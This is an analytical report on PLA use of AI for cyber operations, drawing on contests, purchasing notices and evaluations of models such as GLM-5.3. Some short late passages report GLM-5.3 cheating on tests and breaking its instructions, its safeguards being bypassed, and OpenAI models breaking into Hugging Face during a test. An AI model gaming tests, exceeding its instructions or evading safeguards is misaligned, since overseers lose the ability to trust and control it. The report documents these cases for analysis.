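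If an attack has a 10 percent chance of working on any one of three versions, and the chances are independent, it will work on at least two of them only 2.8 percent of the time. The attacker must also make those two give the same false answer. However, versions that share code may share its flaws, in which case the chances are not independent. The method also does not help when an intruder logs in with a stolen password, because every version will accept it. Running everything several times is expensive, and Cary and Benincasa note that the technique is rare in commercial products and hard to do well.

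An annual contest to test mimic systems began in Nanjing in 2018. One of its hosts is Purple Mountain Laboratory, which Cary (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes as a joint operation of Southeast University and the Strategic Support Force. CGTN's *China-developed cyber mimic defense withstands 500,000 attacks* reports that 22 teams made more than 500,000 attacks in the first contest and the system blocked them all. That number came from the Academy, a co-sponsor, and is less impressive than it looks because a script can make thousands of attempts in an hour. The useful result is that 22 teams failed in the time they had. The PLA did, however, let outside hackers test the technology.

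### Universities and cyber ranges

Two more of Cary's studies look at where AI research might reach hackers. CSET's *Academics, AI, and APTs*, from March 2021, covers six universities that had worked with state hacking groups. All six employed researchers who studied machine learning for cybersecurity. Most of their papers were about defence, such as spotting unusual traffic or classifying malware. The offensive papers dealt mainly with finding and exploiting flaws.

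The universities' ties to the PLA vary a lot. Shanghai Jiao Tong University teaches its cybersecurity degree on a PLA base, and investigators connected some of its computers and email addresses to PLA hacking between 2010 and 2014. Cary told the commission that the university "almost certainly" still supports operations, but admitted that the technical evidence has faded. Harbin Institute of Technology sent many graduates to the PLA's 54th Research Institute. The United States indicted members of that institute over the Equifax theft. Xidian University runs a joint degree with a provincial bureau of the MSS, so its research would be more likely to help civilian spies. Cary concluded that the research matters for operations if it passes from academics to hackers as earlier work did. The study's forecast that AI "almost certainly will not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace" now looks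 too confident.

The other study, *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), covers cyber ranges, which are closed networks where people practise attack and defence and test tools. Nineteen of China's 34 provinces had built or were building one, and *Downrange* examines five with links to the military or the security services. Ranges would be particularly useful for training AI. Some researchers use reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward, to look for the route through a network that is least likely to draw attention. The software needs a large number of attempts to learn, and its early failures on a real target would alert the defenders.

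The best-equipped range was at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which had one of China's most powerful supercomputers and began ordering an AI range in 2019. Its partners included the PLA university that won the first Robot Hacking Game. Li Jianhua, a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor associated with the laboratory, ran a PLA-affiliated group on AI for attack and defence. In a 2018 article, Li recommended using AI to detect intruders and to help with decisions on a range. From this Cary infers that the PLA "may" use the laboratory to practise attacks. For a range in Guiyang, Cary found a publication that mentioned planning network attacks with AI but did not explain how. There is better evidence that PLA teams use ranges for ordinary training. An executive of the company Integrity Tech said they took part in an exercise in Chengdu alongside civilian teams.

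### From research to PLA use

Cary concluded in 2021 that PLA and MSS hacking teams "stand ready to adopt" automated tools. The main precedent was an iPhone exploit that a researcher demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, another Chinese hacking contest. Cary says in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* that the government picked up the exploit within a day and used it against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

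The iPhone precedent is not enough to support Cary's argument. That exploit was ready to use against a phone that millions of people carried, whereas the robot systems worked on programs written for a competition and would have needed much more work to handle real software. The exploit was also used against a domestic minority under surveillance, which makes the security services a more likely user than the PLA.

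Chinese hackers had other sources of security flaws. Since 2021, companies and researchers in China have had to report the flaws they find to the industry ministry within 48 hours and before disclosing them publicly, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) records. Cary told The Record that military and intelligence bodies take part in the ministry's database, so the PLA could learn of flaws that others had already found.

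A stronger connection between the games and real hacking emerged in September 2024, when the FBI said that it had seized control of a network of hijacked devices that Integrity Tech ran, and tied it to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Integrity Tech had hosted all the Robot Hacking Games up to 2021 and owned the format. According to Cary and Benincasa, it also ran the cyber range for the Qiangwang Cup, which the PLA organises. But they do not say that the company's hacking was for the PLA, or that it used a system from the games.

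The American experience is probably the best guide to what the PLA did. The Pentagon gave ForAllSecure a contract to use Mayhem on its own systems, and security companies bought some of the other entries. But by 2021 users were running parts of the technology separately, mostly to find flaws, because they did not trust it to patch software unsupervised and most exploits still needed manual work. PLA researchers very likely used such parts too, since anyone can download a fuzzer and the PLA's 54th Research Institute had patented a fuzzing method. But Cary names no PLA unit that had bought or used a complete system in the years before language models could search code for flaws. The closest purchase mentioned in these studies is in *Downrange*, which says the PLA had bought systems for checking whether antivirus products detect new malware.

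## 2021 to 2026: what purchasing records and analysts show about PLA use of AI in cyber operations

Purchasing notices are the best public evidence of what PLA units want from AI. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) set a baseline by studying PLA contracts from 2020. In a later summary of its purchasing research, CSET listed AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Of these, only "information warfare" might cover network operations, and the summary gives no examples of tools for attacking or defending networks.

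### What Chinese experts doubted

For his 2024 report *Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick of CSET collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated writers produced 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Many of the writers believed that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. They doubted that it could keep its networks secure, maintain communications in a major war or build AI that commanders could trust. They also worried about poor military data and weak testing.

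The doubt about network security matters most for cyber operations. AI that helps a commander choose targets needs intact data, and an enemy inside the network could alter that data. An army worried about this has good reason to spend on network defence first.

Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't be used to measure how common pessimism is. Some authors had no access to secret programmes. Bresnick also counted recommendations as admissions of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer may recommend more research just to get funding. The articles stop in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so they contain little about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

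### The wish list of 2023 and 2024

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, the largest study of PLA purchasing of AI, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (RFPs) that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. RFPs are public notices of what a buyer wants, and the term covers open tenders, requests for quotations, procurement announcements and early disclosures of an intention to buy.

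The researchers searched a larger set of purchasing documents for AI-related keywords, then used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify the relevant ones, translate them and extract the main details. They read a large subset themselves and checked the translations they used against the Chinese. Their definition of "AI-related" covered anything that "may involve" AI, as well as hardware that could run it and the collection or labelling of data. The 9,000 notices therefore include many purchases that only support AI, and some that may have nothing to do with it.

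Many of the budgets were small, and none of the notices was for a major weapons system. Many contractors had to deliver within three to six months of signing. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was running trials, with low expectations for any single project, and trying to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. But many notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded start-ups.

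Trials plausibly explain the large decision-support systems in the collection. Some of the cyber notices may instead come from units buying ordinary security software. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that existing products can do much of what these notices describe. The network maintenance notices seldom mentioned an AI technique, though most called for collecting and analyzing large amounts of data.

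The PLA sought these cyber and related tools:

- software to detect and block intrusions, destroy viruses, find hidden backdoors and display network traffic so that staff could spot anomalies
- a system to collect data on network activity and act automatically against a vulnerability once someone had found it
- an "active cyber defense" platform to hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems, trace them to their source and suggest responses based on their past behaviour
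- AI to test the strength of encryption methods, along with tools for testing encryption against future quantum computers and for measuring quantum software
- monitoring of phones and accounts, including risk scores for people who registered on gambling, loan or pornographic sites
- algorithms to identify radio signals, jam communications (including satellite links) and resist enemy jamming.

The last item is electronic warfare, which Probasco and colleagues treat under communications, but it is part of the Cyberspace Force's job.

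Most of this is defensive. Probasco and colleagues write that the notices show that the PLA intends to adopt advanced capabilities for "offensive cyber operations", but none of the examples in their cyber chapter is plainly a tool for breaking into a foreign network. The active defence platform comes closest, because tracing intruders to their source can involve entering someone else's computers.

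Their other candidate is the encryption notice. It apparently named MISTY1, a cipher the Japanese government used as a standard from 2003 to 2013, and the Feistel design, which many ciphers share. They suggest the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones. That is possible, but China's SM4 cipher uses a variant of the Feistel design, so a Chinese security team would have reason to test such ciphers anyway.

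The lack of clear attack tools in the notices is weak evidence that the PLA did not want them, because the collection contains only public notices and a unit buying exploits would probably use a classified contract. Probasco and colleagues did not count notices by task or technique, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study doesn't show what share of the 9,000 concerned cyber operations or whether that share grew. They withheld references to individual notices because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, though they invite questions about sources. The cyber chapter doesn't name the units that issued the notices, and some may have come from the Information Support Force or a theatre command. Probasco and colleagues also could not tell whether any of the projects produced a working system.

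### A notice for DeepSeek on a cyber range

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint investigation that contains more specific evidence. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), shows that the investigation is mostly about American companies that use Chinese AI. But the committees also examined PLA purchasing records. The notices below come from an Indian news agency's account of the findings, IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

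| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | use and local adaptation on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek | servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | developing software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | writing and checking medical records, helping with clinical decisions |
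| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range |

All of these developers have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. That suits a military buyer because it can keep secret data on its own computers. It also means the developer can't see what the buyer does with the model.

The notice of 10 July is the clearest public sign so far that a PLA buyer wanted a language model to carry out attacks, at least on a practice range. The notice does not make clear what the attacks were for. Defenders training on a range need an opponent, and a model that attacks all day would give them more practice than a small human team could. The same model could also help attackers rehearse an operation or improve their tools. Using the model on a range avoids the concerns about trust that Bresnick reports, because a mistake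 on a closed network damages nothing outside it.

IANS did not name the unit that issued the notice or report a contract award, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The chairmen were arguing for tighter limits on Chinese models in federal contracts and critical infrastructure, so they had reason to pick out the most alarming notices. Still, a notice with a date, a named model and a stated purpose is better evidence than most of what PLA officers have written about AI.

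### The visits to Zhipu

In an annex, the committees reported that people associated with the Cyberspace Force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. IANS notes that they did not say what the visitors discussed.

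In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement. The evidence for the visits may be in the classified annex to the committees' report, which outsiders cannot check. IANS's story includes no reply from Zhipu or the Chinese government.

If the committees are right about the visitors, this is the only public evidence linking the Cyberspace Force itself, rather than the PLA in general, to a developer of language models. But the several visits could have been for a sales pitch, a security inspection or joint work on hacking. Zhipu also released its strongest model for cyber work in August, which presumably interested other customers too.

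### What the models could do by late 2026

That model was GLM-5.3. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, explains that ExploitBench measures whether a model can build a complete, working exploit from a known vulnerability. NIST and its British counterparts used the test to assess a model from the Kimi family, which the PLA's notice of May 2026 also named.

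Zhipu also reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) rates 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, so more than half were minor. It also reports that the model performed worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

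These discoveries could help the PLA even if it never runs the model. If China's 2021 reporting rules covered them, the PLA could have learned of serious flaws through the industry ministry's database before the software's owners patched them. No source reports that this happened.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. The paper comes from Anthropic, an American company that competes with Zhipu and has an interest in warning about unrestricted rivals. But NIST had published its own assessment on 17 September. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

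Fasano and colleagues also got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model. This weakness matters more for criminals than for the PLA, because a military unit with the model on its own servers can retrain it to remove refusals. The House committees estimate that this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

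Reliability is a bigger problem for a military user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions. An operator inside a foreign network needs a tool that stays within its instructions, because one careless step can alert the defenders.

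In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, Hugging Face's staff ran Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, on their own servers to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. Commercial models had refused the work because the records contained live attack code and passwords. Zhipu, which publicised the case, said that GLM-5.2 cut days of work to hours. Zhipu had also adapted the model to run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, so a PLA unit would not need American chips to use it. However, Probasco and colleagues found notices in which the PLA asked for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.

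Cary found no complete system for finding, exploiting and patching flaws in ordinary software. Five years later, a Chinese company was giving away a model that could find and exploit such flaws. A PLA unit could download the model without publishing a purchasing notice, so purchasing records are likely to show the servers and training platforms used with such models but miss much of the models' use.

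### Attacks by "state-sponsored" groups

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did most of the hands-on work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. This is much stronger evidence that AI was used than any tender, but Anthropic did not attribute the attack to the PLA, and "state-sponsored" could equally mean the MSS or a contractor. Anthropic caught the group because the group used Claude through the company's own service, whereas DeepSeek could not have monitored a copy of its model running on a PLA network.

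The AI model used in an attack is weak evidence of who carried it out. Hackers breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model, both of which anyone could have downloaded.

American officials often use only the same general label. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms that it said "China state-sponsored hackers" had used against critical infrastructure. According to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that the American statement "lacks factual evidence" and called the United States the world's biggest hacking empire. In the newspaper's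 account, neither statement mentions the PLA or AI.

### Where analysts differ

The Pentagon has concentrated on what China wants cyber operations to achieve. Probasco and colleagues summarise its reports as saying that China aims to disrupt an enemy's command systems, supplies and critical infrastructure to slow its decisions. The Pentagon's 2024 report also describes "multi-domain precision warfare", a PLA concept in which AI helps find weak points in an enemy's military systems for the PLA to strike. This concept gives the PLA a reason to want AI for mapping foreign networks, but the report describes a concept rather than actual use, and Kania had inferred much the same ambition in 2017.

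*Joseph Lin Testimony* (Lin, 2026) quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which warns that if the United States intervened over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions to the transportation sector". The passage does not mention AI. If the agencies are right, the PLA can already do much of what it would want in a war by older methods, and AI would mainly save labour.

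Probasco and colleagues make the strongest claim about the PLA's use of AI, concluding that it is "broadly experimenting" and has taken concrete steps to acquire the technology. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how well it is adopting what it buys, and the purchasing notices they studied can't support much more than this. The notices of 2026 support the same conclusion, but by then the PLA was naming particular models and, in one case, seeking AI for attack.

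Sources disagree more sharply about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The House committees write that the assumption of a safe six-month gap "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The committees rely mainly on one ability, building complete exploits, in which Zhipu came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry uses a combined index of cyber skills, which is a better guide to the overall gap. But the committees have a point that a six-month gap is not safe, because many organisations take longer than that to patch their systems.

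For the PLA, the delay between a model's release and its use in a working unit may matter more than the gap between Chinese and American models. Staff have to connect the model to their own tools, test it and persuade commanders to rely on it. Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in models does not guarantee that its military will adopt AI faster than the PLA. The short contracts they found suggest the PLA is trying to get models into use sooner.
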